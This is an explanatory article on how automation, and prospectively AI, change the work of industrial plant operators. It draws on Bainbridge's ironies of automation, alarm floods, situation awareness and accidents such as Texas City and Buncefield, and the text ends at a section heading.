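# How automation and artificial intelligence change the work of industrial operators

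## What does a plant operator do, and what can automation take over?

A plant operator is responsible for running an industrial process, such as refining crude oil, generating electricity, making steel or pasteurising milk, usually from a control room. In all of these processes, material and energy move through large equipment and keep changing whether or not anyone attends to them, so a person or an automatic system has to keep correcting the flow.

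Automatic controllers now do most of this correcting. The operator sets their targets, watches the results and steps in when they cannot handle a situation. Since the 1980s, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have asked how this division of work affects operators' skill, their understanding of the plant and their ability to take over. Artificial intelligence broadens the question because it can also do the interpreting and choosing.

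### A shift in the control room

In *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, Kluge (2014) describes a typical refinery shift team of a shift leader, one console operator and two to five field operators, who work outside among the pumps and pipes. The shift begins with a handover from the previous team. According to Cogent's *Control room operations in downstream operations* (2019), a British occupational standard for refinery and fuel control rooms, a competent operator follows the handover procedure before accepting responsibility, makes sure that the operating instructions are complete and that the plant's settings match them, and checks that the control equipment works.

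When the plant is running normally, the control room is quiet. The operator watches three or four screens of pipe diagrams, trend lines and bar charts, and in some plants can call up a thousand others with more detail. The operator logs readings at set intervals and occasionally changes a target, perhaps because the quality of the raw material has changed. Much of the job is talking to other people. The operator telephones a field operator to ask for a look at a pump or to have a doubtful sensor reading compared with the equipment itself, keeps track of maintenance work outside, and answers engineers and managers who want to know how the plant is running. Operators of neighbouring units also need to hear about changes, because an adjustment in one unit can upset the next.

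Monitoring a plant takes skill. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, a series of field studies at two nuclear plants during normal operation, found that much the same factors made monitoring difficult at both, and that operators had developed strategies to make it easier. The refining trade magazine PTQ (2025) recommends bar charts that show where each quantity sits within its normal range, so that the operator can see a drift before any alarm sounds. The operator must then decide whether the drift is worth acting on, while also maintaining yield and quality and limiting energy use.

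Start-up is a different kind of work. In a large continuous plant it comes rarely and may take many hours or even days, and the operator has to carry out a long sequence of actions in the right order. Written procedures cover it, but Kluge points out that the operator must get it nearly right at the first attempt, often after a long time without practice. (Plants that produce in batches start up far more often, so there it is closer to routine.)

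The restart of a unit at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 went wrong because a distillation tower held too much liquid. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*, the night shift had filled the tower and left the level at its base reading 100 per cent, with the high-level alarm on. The day operator began feeding the tower again at 9:52 a.m., at 20,000 barrels a day, but heavy product did not start to flow out of the bottom until 1:00 p.m. At a steady rate, about 2,600 barrels would have gone in by then, and the level sensor could not measure the rise because it was fully submerged. The tower flooded, and the explosions that began at about 1:20 p.m. killed 15 workers and injured 180 others, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* (2007).

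A disturbance can also occur after weeks of steady operation. The operator must notice it, find the cause, predict where it will lead and choose a countermeasure. This is hard in a large plant because many quantities depend on one another, so a single fault pushes several of them out of range. Kluge cites an estimate that a severe failure in a nuclear plant can change 500 alarm indicators in the first minute and more than 800 within two minutes. The process also responds slowly, so a correction may take minutes to show an effect. The operator's goals can conflict too, because shutting down makes the plant safe but stops production and requires an expensive restart. When no written procedure fits, the operator has to reason from a mental model, which is his or her own understanding of how the plant and its automation behave.

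### How a control loop holds a level

Most of the automation in a plant consists of control loops. A control loop repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with its target and acts to correct the difference. A tank with an outlet valve is a simple example.

Suppose the tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and its level is at the target of 2 metres, with liquid entering and leaving at 20 cubic metres an hour. The level rises at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the floor area. If the inflow increases to 25 cubic metres an hour and nobody adjusts the valve, the level rises by (25 − 20) / 10, or half a metre an hour, until the tank overflows.

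A controller can open the valve in proportion to the error, the difference between the measured and target levels. If it adds 10 cubic metres an hour of outflow for every metre of error, the level rises until the error reaches half a metre, where the two flows balance because 20 + 10 × 0.5 = 25. The level then settles at 2.5 metres instead of 2. Engineers therefore usually add a second correction that keeps growing for as long as any error remains, opening the valve further until the level is back at 2 metres.

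At the end of this episode, the level is the same as at the beginning. The only sign of the extra inflow is that the valve is further open, so an operator who looks only at the level will miss it. The controller can compensate only until the valve is fully open. If the fully open valve passes 30 cubic metres an hour and the inflow reaches 32, the level rises by 0.2 metres an hour even though the controller is still on.

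A refinery runs many such loops through a distributed control system, a network of computers that also supplies the operator's screens. Kluge describes the resulting division of work as an inner and an outer loop. In a blast furnace, the automatic inner loop supplies the energy needed to reach a given temperature, while the operator, in the outer loop, sets that temperature and watches whether the furnace reaches it.

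### The layers around the loop

Control loops fail, so engineers add further protections. The tank might have an alarm at 3 metres and a separate switch that automatically closes the inlet at 3.5 metres. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the usual order of protections. Basic control keeps the process in its normal range. If a pressure or temperature rises too far, an alarm alerts the operator, who tries to bring it back. If that fails, a safety instrumented system, which is a dedicated automatic shutdown system, takes over. Relief valves, containment walls and the emergency services come after that.

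So the operator is one of the layers, but an unusual one. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* notes that a relief valve or a safety system acts automatically, whereas an operator responds to an alarm manually and can make mistakes. The response also works only if the alarm sounds, the operator understands it, and there is time and some means of acting. Engineers sometimes add interlocks, simple automatic rules such as one that stops a pump when a tank is full. *Safety Controls, Alarms, and Interlocks As IPLs* lists these as a separate type of safeguard, alongside controls, alarms and safety instrumented systems.

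How well several safety layers protect a plant depends on how independently they fail. Chemical Processing's *Designing Instrumentation and Control for Process Safety* gives the example of a process that would have one accident a year without protection, and five layers that each cut the frequency by a factor of ten. If the layers are independent, the expected frequency falls to one accident in 100,000 years. If most of them run inside a single control system, one failure can disable them together. The control system then counts as one layer and the mechanical protection as another, so the expected frequency is one accident in 100 years.

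Sharing of this kind contributed to the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England on 11 December 2005. According to TWinFM's *Buncefield* (2015), Tank 912 had a gauge that let staff follow the filling and an independent high-level switch meant to stop it automatically. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) reports that petrol began to flow into the tank at about 7 p.m. the evening before, at 550 cubic metres an hour. From about 3 a.m. the gauge reading stayed the same while the tank kept filling. The tank should have been full by 5:20. A diagram of the accident from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows that the alarms took their signal from the same gauge, so the fault that froze the display disabled them too, and that the high-level switch was in the wrong position. Petrol overflowed and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded.

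### Supervisory control and situation awareness

In supervisory control, an operator sets goals for automatic controllers, watches them and intervenes when needed. The controllers make the rapid corrections, while the operator acts intermittently. The quality of an intervention depends heavily on how well the operator understands the state of the process at that moment.

Researchers call this understanding situation awareness. Endsley's standard definition, from 1995, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) gives the example of a power-plant operator, who has to combine separate readings into one picture of how the system should be running so that deviations stand out.

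The Buncefield tank illustrates each level. Perception means noticing that the gauge reading is constant and that the pipeline is still delivering petrol. Comprehension means realising that the gauge must be wrong, because the level in a filling tank cannot stay constant. Projection means working out how long is left before the tank is full. At 3 a.m., it had room for roughly 1,280 cubic metres and was due to be full at 5:20. An operator could read the gauge correctly all night and still fail at comprehension. The gauge had stuck repeatedly before, and according to the Joint Research Centre diagram, staff had taken to timing the filling of tanks with alarm clocks, a way of doing the projection without the gauge.

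Endsley kept situation awareness separate from decision and action. Even a capable person will decide badly with a false picture of the situation, and someone with a perfect picture may still choose wrongly or be unable to act. The depot's staff had few ways to act. According to an account published by IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, they watched three incoming pipelines while also filling road tankers. They had no control over two of the pipelines, and could stop the flow from these only by telephoning another terminal, through the high-level switch, or from a manual call point on a neighbouring site. With better awareness, they would have known to make the telephone call, and by when. Operators who mainly supervise can lose this awareness, which is one reason it matters how much of the work a machine does, and which part.

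### Stages, levels and degree of automation

The word "automated" is too coarse for this purpose, since it covers both an alarm and an automatic shutdown. The most widely used way to describe the differences comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because in their view automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it.

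Their model divides a task into four stages, which on the tank look like this:

- **Gathering information:** measuring the level and the flows and putting them on a screen.
- **Interpreting it:** working out that the level is rising because the outlet has partly blocked.
- **Choosing:** deciding to reduce the inflow and not to open a drain.
- **Acting:** moving the valve.

A machine can take part in any of these stages, and its level of automation in each is the share of the work it does. In the interpreting stage, an alarm that signals only that something is wrong is at a lower level than one that identifies the condition. In the acting stage, a machine that waits for the operator's approval is at a lower level than one that acts unless the operator vetoes it, and one that allows no veto is higher still.

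Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, take from Wickens and colleagues the idea that joins stages and levels into one measure, the degree of automation. It rises when a machine works at a higher level within a stage, and also when it extends to a later stage. Four devices on the same tank, with the level climbing, give an ascending order:

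| Device | What the machine does | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Measures the level and signals that it has passed a limit | Finding the cause, choosing a response, carrying it out |
| Diagnosis aid | Also names the probable cause, such as a blocked outlet | Checking the diagnosis, choosing a response, carrying it out |
| Adviser | Also recommends what to do | Judging the advice and carrying it out |
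| Closed-loop controller | Measures the level, selects the valve position and moves the valve | Setting the target, watching, taking over if the loop fails |

The diagnosis aid and the adviser are both decision support, software that predicts, diagnoses or recommends but leaves the action to the operator.

The ranking is clearest when each device does everything the one below it does and something more. Manzey and colleagues built aids of this kind for a simulated control task: one names the fault, the next also lists actions to take, and the most automated also carries out those actions once the operator has confirmed the plan. An ordinary level controller is harder to rank. It chooses and acts, but it interprets the situation only by subtracting one number from another, and it opens the valve in the same way whether the inflow has surged or the outlet has begun to clog. The diagnosis aid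 does more interpretation than the controller does. The degree of automation is therefore most useful for comparing different designs for the same task. It describes a whole plant poorly, because highly automated loops run alongside diagnosis that people still do themselves. It also does not distinguish a controller whose rule an engineer wrote from a learned controller, which got its rule by training on data or in a simulator, as long as both do the same share of the work.

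## How did automation and computer screens change the work before AI?

By the early 1980s, a plant could run automatically in normal operation, with operators handling start-ups and disturbances. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a plant can increase the problems with human operators that its designers hope to remove. She called such results ironies because they are the opposite of what one would expect.

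### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who think operators are unreliable and inefficient will try to take them out of the system. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, trace this opinion to Paul Fitts, a pioneer of human factors, who wrote in 1951 that people were fallible compared with machines and proposed dividing work by asking which functions each should perform. Bainbridge replies that designers make errors too, and that these can be a major source of trouble in operation, though she gives no figures because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers so hard to interpret. Designers also automate only what they know how to automate, so operators get the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support.

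Those tasks are watching the automatic system and, when it fails, either calling someone more experienced or taking over. Taking over means steadying the process by hand and finding the fault. Operators used to learn both by controlling the plant every day, and automation ends that practice. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, so they should be more skilled and less busy than average at that moment. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

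Watching an automatic controller is harder than it looks. The company installed the controller because it does the work better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check it. Bainbridge thought it humanly impossible to stay alert for a whole shift, but even an operator who could would have to know what the process ought to be doing. In a batch process, the correct temperature may change from minute to minute, so knowing it takes special training or a special display.

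The computer's decisions are even harder to check. If engineers can write down all the rules for a decision, a computer will apply them faster and more exactly than a person, and to more quantities at once. For example, a program might reset the feed, heating and cooling of a distillation column every minute to find the cheapest operation within a dozen limits. If it reduces the steam, the operator can see that the column is still within its limits, but cannot tell whether the new setting is right without repeating the program's calculation, and there is no time for that. The operator can only judge whether the decision seems acceptable. If the company gave the decision to a computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator now has to approve the result with that same inadequate judgement, which is why Bainbridge calls the monitor's task impossible. Under her solution, the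 computer would have to decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even where a different method would control the plant more efficiently.

### Status and pay

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the person who has it. Skilled operators know that they can take over if they have to. Without that confidence, the job is one of the worst kinds. It is boring but carries great responsibility, and it gives operators no opportunity to acquire the abilities that the responsibility demands.

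Skill also gives workers status at the plant and in their community. When automation reduces the job to monitoring, operators may insist on keeping their high pay as the last symbol of a status the work no longer justifies. Bainbridge counts the resulting pay differences among the ironies of automation, but gives no wage data.

A preliminary Dutch study from 1979 compared the characteristics of control systems with operators' health and feeling of achievement. Operators reported less stress and better health where the process was easy to control, whether by people or by adequate automatic systems, and where the information about it fitted together. Those with more varied activities also reported a stronger feeling of achievement. These are only correlations, but they suggest that automation need not harm operators if it works well and leaves them with varied work.

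### How far the argument depends on the plant

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, because it avoids much of the difficulty of having an operator take over. For example, a switch can close a tank's inlet if doing so loses only a few minutes of production. Manual shutdown can also work if the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thinks the plant should not be built. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time by using responses they have drilled on a realistic simulator.

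The problem is therefore worst where shutdowns are expensive or dangerous and failures are rare, but slow enough that people are still expected to deal with them. Large refinery units often fit this description because they are expensive to stop and, as the Texas City explosion showed, dangerous to restart. Operators who handle alarms throughout the day get plenty of practice in thinking about the process. The most successful automatic systems give them little of this practice, so they may need the greatest investment in training.

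The difficulty of monitoring depends more on the controller than on the plant. An operator can easily check a single level controller, because the outlet valve should open when the level rises above its target. The task becomes impossible in Bainbridge's sense only when a computer uses so many quantities that nobody can follow its decisions. Bainbridge draws on experiments on memory, attention and manual control, several of them in aviation, and does not compare any plant before and after automation. She explains why supervision should be difficult, but does not measure how often operators fail at it.

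Hollnagel and Dekker extend the argument beyond automation to training, procedures and design, which they say are also meant to make people behave more predictably. They argue that real work always differs from what planners imagined, so people have to adapt. Their detailed examples come from aviation and surgery, but the alarm clocks at the Buncefield depot are an industrial example. The clocks made up for a gauge that kept sticking, and they also made it easier to keep filling tanks without repairing the gauge. Such adaptations can keep a plant running while making it less safe.

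### What remained unsolved

Strauch's 2017 review, *Ironies of Automation*, borrows Bainbridge's title and concludes that the problems she described were still unsolved more than three decades later. Strauch was an investigator at the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that examines transport accidents. Most of his cases involve aircraft and ships, but one involves a pipeline.

In 2010 an oil pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan. Alarms sounded almost at once in the control centre, hundreds of miles away in Edmonton, Canada. The operators attributed them to a column separation, a gap in the liquid that can form where a pipeline climbs and descends. Operators close such a gap by pumping to raise the pressure, but in a broken pipe this forces oil out through the break. They ran the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, and continued to believe the cause was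 a column separation for more than 17 hours, until someone at the site told them what had happened. Over 800,000 gallons escaped, and the clean-up cost the company more than $1 billion.

The operators had asked their supervisors for help, and the supervisors accepted a subordinate's explanation, which made that subordinate the team's real leader. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that calling a supervisor helps only if the supervisor has kept the relevant knowledge fresh. Simulator training had not prepared the controllers either, because the sessions had become routine and did not resemble the accident.

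Strauch adds difficulties that were less visible in 1983. Designers keep adding functions because the technology allows it, and companies seldom teach all of them because training costs money. People can therefore qualify to operate a system without fully understanding it, then learn the rest on the job from colleagues who may not fully understand it either. His evidence for this comes from cockpits and a ship's bridge. He also lists questions that research had not yet answered, including which displays would let an operator find the common cause of several alarms, and how to maintain manual and diagnostic skills without giving up the efficiency of automation.

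Despite the problems Bainbridge described, Strauch reports that accidents have become less frequent in air transport, refineries and nuclear power stations, and credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. He expects those problems to last because no developer can guarantee a system without faults, so regulators and the public will keep requiring people to stand by. Accidents chosen after the event can show how such people fail, but not how many others in the same position found the fault in time.

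### From the machinery to the screen

The computers that took over control also changed what operators could perceive. The best-known account is *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) by Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School. She interviewed and observed workers in several organisations, including American pulp and paper mills where operators had moved from beside the machinery into computerised control rooms.

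The experienced workers had known the process through their senses. They judged pulp by feel and smell, and paper by touching the roll. A boiler operator could tell how the fire was burning from its colour and the sound of the boiler, and knew from the shade which adjustment to make. They had learned most of this on the job and found much of it hard to put into words.

In the control room, operators worked from numbers. To use a reading, they had to know what the instrument measured and where, relate it to other readings, and infer the condition of pulp they could no longer see. Zuboff called the older abilities action-centred skills and the new ones intellective skills. The change unsettled some workers, who felt cut off from a process they were still responsible for and wanted to go out and look before they believed the screen.

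Zuboff's most influential idea is that a computer can both *automate* work, by performing a task in a person's place, and *informate* it, her word for producing a record that makes the process visible in a new way. The level controller described earlier does both. It holds the level, and the computer's record of the valve position reveals a change in the inflow that workers beside the tank might never have noticed.

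A company chooses how much use it makes of that record. Zuboff found that managers were reluctant to use computers in this second way because it meant sharing knowledge and decisions that had been theirs. Where managers wanted only to replace labour, operators lost their old skills and had little chance to develop new ones. Zuboff's work adds to Bainbridge's account by showing that the automation that takes away hands-on practice also produces data from which operators could learn the process, if the company gives them the time, training and authority to use it. Her interviews record how the change felt to people who had mastered the earlier job, but they cannot show whether those people controlled the mills better or worse from the screen. Smell and touch had always given operators incomplete information, since much of what matters in a plant is sealed inside steel equipment.

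### A plant in pieces

A screen shows only part of a plant at a time, so an operator may have to page between displays and remember readings to see how one unit affects another. When such displays were new, Bainbridge wrote that operators should not have to change pages to get the information for a single decision, or to find out about trouble in a part of the plant they are not thinking about. She also warned that a display designed for normal operation can hide the early signs of abnormal operation.

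Alarms are supposed to make up for the screens' narrow view by directing the operator to the right place. Both the screens and the alarms failed at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to *Explosion et incendies*, a note on the accident by the Belgian government's Direction risques chimiques, a thunderstorm had upset the whole refinery, and all but one of the units had shut down during the morning. In the unit still running, a low liquid level caused several valves to close. When the level recovered, one valve stayed shut while the control room showed it as open, and several columns and vessels overfilled. Liquid eventually reached the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded.

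The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the explosion. Its paper *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms that operators had been receiving for five hours. According to the official investigation report, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of 25 a minute.

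The operators also had no screen that showed the unit as a whole. Comparing the flow into each vessel with the flow out would have exposed the false valve signal, because a vessel cannot keep filling if its outlet is open and carrying the full flow away. The official report recommended overview displays that show this balance. The explosion had other causes besides screens and alarms. HSE's summary of the case, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, also lists poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

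### How an alarm flood arises

An alarm flood can happen even when the alarm system is working correctly. Engineers usually set alarms one at a time, each with its own limit on one quantity, and each may be sensible by itself. But when a pump stops, the flow falls, the vessel before it fills, the vessel after it empties, and temperatures and pressures change, so a single fault sets off dozens of alarms. Computers made the problem worse by making alarms easier to add. On an old panel, every alarm needed its own wiring and a lamp, whereas in a distributed control system an engineer can add one by typing in a limit.

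A few badly set alarms can also produce most of the alarm activity in ordinary operation. HPOG, an oil and gas group that publishes guidance on human performance, describes a petrochemical plant that averaged one alarm a minute, where nine alarms accounted for 85 per cent of the activity. One of them went off 921 times in a week. Thirty others were permanently on, so operators could learn nothing from them.

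EEMUA, a British association of engineering equipment users, published a guide to alarms after Milford Haven, and it became the standard reference. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that the guide sets a limit of one alarm every ten minutes on average in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. IChemE reproduces a common definition of an alarm flood, which starts when more than ten alarms occur in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

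| Situation | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|
| EEMUA guide, steady operation | 1 at most, on average |
| EEMUA guide, first ten minutes after a major upset | fewer than 10 |
| HPOG's petrochemical plant, average | about 10 |
| Esso's Longford gas plant, Australia, during one incident | about 120 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | about 250 |

HPOG observes that in an emergency, people who face as few as ten alarms a minute will soon stop using the alarm list. Operators at Milford Haven faced 25 a minute. Operators at Longford were used to at least 300 or 400 alarms on an ordinary day, when the guide's limit would allow 144.

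Under HSE's principles, every alarm should be relevant, have a defined response, and leave the operator enough time to carry it out, so an alarm that requires no action can be removed. The petrochemical plant reviewed its alarms, removed a quarter of them and changed another 15 per cent. The average rate fell by only 26 per cent, to about seven in ten minutes, which is still seven times the guide's limit. Reducing alarms evidently takes persistence, and even with a well-kept list, the operator still has to work out which fault connects the alarms on it.

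### Operating from the shore

Operators who work entirely from screens don't need to be near the equipment they run. The Norwegian oil company Aker BP plans to run Yggdrasil, a group of oil and gas fields more than 150 kilometres out in the North Sea, from land. *Aker BP sends Hugin B topside to Yggdrasil in the Norwegian North Sea* (PortNews, July 2026) reports that the operations centre and control room will be in Stavanger. Two of the three platforms, Hugin B and Munin, will normally have nobody on board, and Aker BP hopes to leave the third, Hugin A, empty for periods as well.

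The field has not yet produced any oil. Offshore's *Aker BP switches on power from shore for North Sea Yggdrasil project*, an account of the company's second-quarter results for 2026, reports that the field now has electricity from the Norwegian grid and that start-up is still planned for 2027. Any judgment of how well people can run it from Stavanger is therefore still based on its design and on expectations.

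There is a strong case for moving operators ashore, because fewer people have to fly out by helicopter and live beside high-pressure oil and gas, and one specialist can help several installations. Aker BP has already done some subsea work this way. The company says in Offshore's *Remote Idun Nord subsea intervention delivers time savings for Aker BP* that a team on land stabilised a well in 12 hours, with a vessel's crew on site and an underwater robot controlled from shore. It says the traditional method would have taken an offshore rotation of up to 14 days.

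On an empty platform, control room operators no longer have a field operator to telephone about a doubtful reading. HSE warns that communication often suffers when companies centralise control, and that operators can lose their hands-on overview of the plant. Aker BP's strategy relies on drones and robots for much of the observation and inspection. They can carry cameras and other sensors to places that someone has chosen to inspect, but a person walking past a pump may also notice a smell or vibration that nobody had thought to check for.

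The plans go further than moving the operators. In POWER, a trade magazine, a vice-president of Siemens Energy, which supplies the platforms' control systems, describes the long-term ambition of starting the platforms with a single button. He says this is difficult because pumps, compressors and other equipment have to start in a precise order while the pressure at the wells changes from day to day, and one wrong step can lose as much as a week's production. Start-up was one of the tasks that the designers Bainbridge described still left to people. If the button works, the operators in Stavanger will seldom carry out the sequence themselves. When an automatic start-up stops halfway, they will have to work out why from their screens or send someone by helicopter to look.

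## Why does a supervising operator lose track of the plant?

When an automatic sequence stops halfway, the operator who takes over has to know what the plant is doing and why. An operator who no longer follows the process closely enough to take over well is "out of the loop". In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, a paper for process-safety engineers, Kaber and Endsley (1997) write that such operators typically miss changes, trust the controller too much, lose situation awareness and forget how to control the process by hand.

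An operator can lose track of the plant within a single shift, whereas manual skill fades slowly. This can happen for any of four reasons. Attention fades when little happens. People check an automatic system less once it has proved reliable. Someone who only watches the process does not develop the same up-to-date understanding of it as someone who controls it. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, a rested operator who distrusts the automation can still miss a leak if the controller is replacing the lost liquid.

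### Attention fades when little happens

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines missed more of them as their watch went on. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, reproduced the problem in the laboratory. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small jumps, one every second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double jump and the watcher had to press a key. Watchers missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

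Bainbridge relied on such studies when she wrote that people can watch a display on which very little happens effectively for only about half an hour. This claim goes further than Mackworth's figures support, since his watchers still caught nearly three quarters of the double jumps at the end of two hours. But they had a signal every two and a half minutes on average and knew exactly what it would look like. A plant operator may wait years for a particular fault and may never have seen it before.

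In other ways, monitoring is easier in the control room than in the laboratory, because operators have other work to do and seldom stare at one dial for two hours. Mackworth's result applies best to a quiet night shift in a plant that needs almost no adjustment, and least to a busy day with maintenance crews on site.

Companies have long tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings at set times. Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator could have logged the frozen gauge at Buncefield every half hour without noticing that the reading had stopped changing. Another suggestion is to add artificial faults so that operators have more to detect, but she warns that they will stop trusting the computer if it appears to fail more often.

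It is also hard to tell from outside whether an operator is paying attention. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a research review, compares supervising automation with reading while thinking about something else. Readers whose minds wander understand less of the text, even though it is in front of them. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a study of eye movements in a supervisory task, treats losing interest in the task and becoming less alert as separate conditions. An operator may therefore need either something useful to do or a rest, depending on which has happened.

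### People check reliable automation less

Complacency means checking an automatic system less than its reliability and the stakes call for. It can grow over months as the system keeps working well, whereas attention declines within an hour and recovers after a break. A well-rested operator may be just as complacent as a tired one. Bainbridge expected operators to monitor automatic equipment poorly once it had worked acceptably for a long time.

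In the best-known experiment on complacency, reported in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to steer and manage fuel in a simulated flight while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The participants also had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about 82 per cent when it kept switching between high and low. In a further test, participants whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the faults the system missed.

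Steady reliability therefore reduced checking mainly when people had something else to do. Giving a supervising operator more tasks to relieve boredom during quiet hours may keep the operator more awake but leave less time for checking the automation. But flying a simulator for a short session is very different from running a refinery, and the experiment cannot show how much less operators check after years with the same controller.

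*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) describes Endsley's automation conundrum: as automation becomes more reliable, people pay less attention to it and become less able to intervene when it fails. More reliable automation can still be safer overall. Suppose a controller fails ten times a year and its operator misses one failure in ten. A better controller fails once a year, but the operator has grown complacent and misses half of its failures. The operator then misses one failure every two years instead of one a year. The plant is safer, although it will seem less safe to anyone who looks only at how the operator handled the latest failure.

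Investigators can also blame complacency too readily. An operator responsible for hundreds of control loops can check only a few at a time, so some faults will go unseen even if they divide their attention sensibly. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed fault does not show complacency until someone has worked out how often the operator should have looked. A check every two hours is enough for a fault that takes four hours to do any damage, but no reasonable checking routine will catch one that takes five minutes, so the plant needs an alarm or an automatic response for it.

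### Watching does not build a running picture

An operator who controls a process by hand knows more than the current readings. Bainbridge used the term "working storage" for the predictions and decisions the operator keeps in mind for later use. For example, the operator remembers reducing the steam ten minutes ago, expects the temperature to fall for another five, and plans to increase the feed after that.

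Suppose a second operator walks in and sees the same temperature falling. Someone may have lowered it deliberately, or a heater may have failed. Both operators have identical screens, but only the one who reduced the steam can tell at once whether the reading is normal. The newcomer has to check the trends and the log, or ask.

Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who supervise an automatic controller may know as little about the process as someone who has just arrived, even after a whole day in the room, because the controller has made the adjustments. If they have to act quickly, they must do so with very little information. The manual operators chose to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early, but nobody had measured how much time they needed.

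Car drivers appear to recover faster than plant operators. In the studies that Saghafian and colleagues reviewed, people often needed about 27 seconds to put aside another activity before taking control of an automated car. A driver can see most of what matters by looking at the road, but much of a plant's condition depends on what happened hours earlier and elsewhere, so the figure is of little use for estimating how long a control room operator needs.

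Laboratory experiments support the idea that acting helps people notice trouble. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites work by Wickens and Kessel in which people removed from control reacted to failures more slowly and less accurately. But Bainbridge observed that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the quantities they use for control, and may be just as poor as supervising operators at noticing changes in other quantities. Giving an operator one valve to control by hand would keep them aware of that part of the plant, but might do little to help them notice changes elsewhere.

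### A controller can hide a fault

The first three problems concern the operator, but the fourth comes from the controller. The controller can hide a change by holding a level steady, as in the earlier example of extra inflow. Bainbridge warned that it can "camouflage" a failure in this way until the failure is beyond control.

Suppose a tank sends 100 cubic metres an hour to the next unit. A level controller adjusts the inlet valve, which can supply at most 120. The tank starts to leak, and the leak grows by 2 cubic metres an hour every hour. After *t* hours, the controller has to supply 100 + 2*t* to keep the level constant. It can do this for 10 hours, until the valve is fully open.

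After that, the tank loses more than it receives. If *s* is the number of hours since the valve reached its limit, the shortfall is 2*s* cubic metres an hour, which adds up to a total loss of *s*² cubic metres. If the low-level alarm sounds when the contents have fallen by 20 cubic metres, it sounds √20, or about 4.5, hours after the valve reached its limit. By then the leak is about 29 cubic metres an hour.

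| Hours since the leak began | Leak (m³/h) | Inflow (m³/h) | Total leaked (m³) | Fall in contents (m³) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 110 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 120 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 24 | 120 | 144 | 4 |
| 14.5 | 29 | 120 | 209 | 20 |

Without the controller, the inflow would have stayed at 100 and the level would have started to fall at once. The same alarm would have sounded about 4.5 hours after the leak began, when the leak had reached 9 cubic metres an hour. The controller delays the alarm by exactly 10 hours, during which the leak more than triples.

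Automatic control also removes the operator's simplest response. In the uncontrolled tank, the operator can hold the level by opening the inlet valve further while someone looks for the leak. In the controlled tank, the valve is already fully open when the alarm sounds, so the operator has to cut the flow to the next unit from 100 to about 91 cubic metres an hour to stop the level falling, and keep cutting it as the leak grows.

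The controller has worked correctly throughout, and the plant's computer has recorded evidence of the leak. Five hours into the leak, the tank's level is constant even though 110 cubic metres an hour enter and only 100 leave through the normal outlet. An alarm set to sound when the two flows differ by 5 cubic metres an hour would go off after two and a half hours, when only about 6 cubic metres had escaped. It would need accurate meters, because an error of a few per cent in either flow would either cause a false alarm or hide the leak. Bainbridge recommended more generally that the automatic system should monitor itself for unusual movements and that its failures should be obvious.

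Kaber and Endsley give an example from aviation. One engine of a Boeing 747 gradually lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot kept correcting for the effect on the aircraft. The crew did not realise what was happening until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

### An experiment that separates watching from attention

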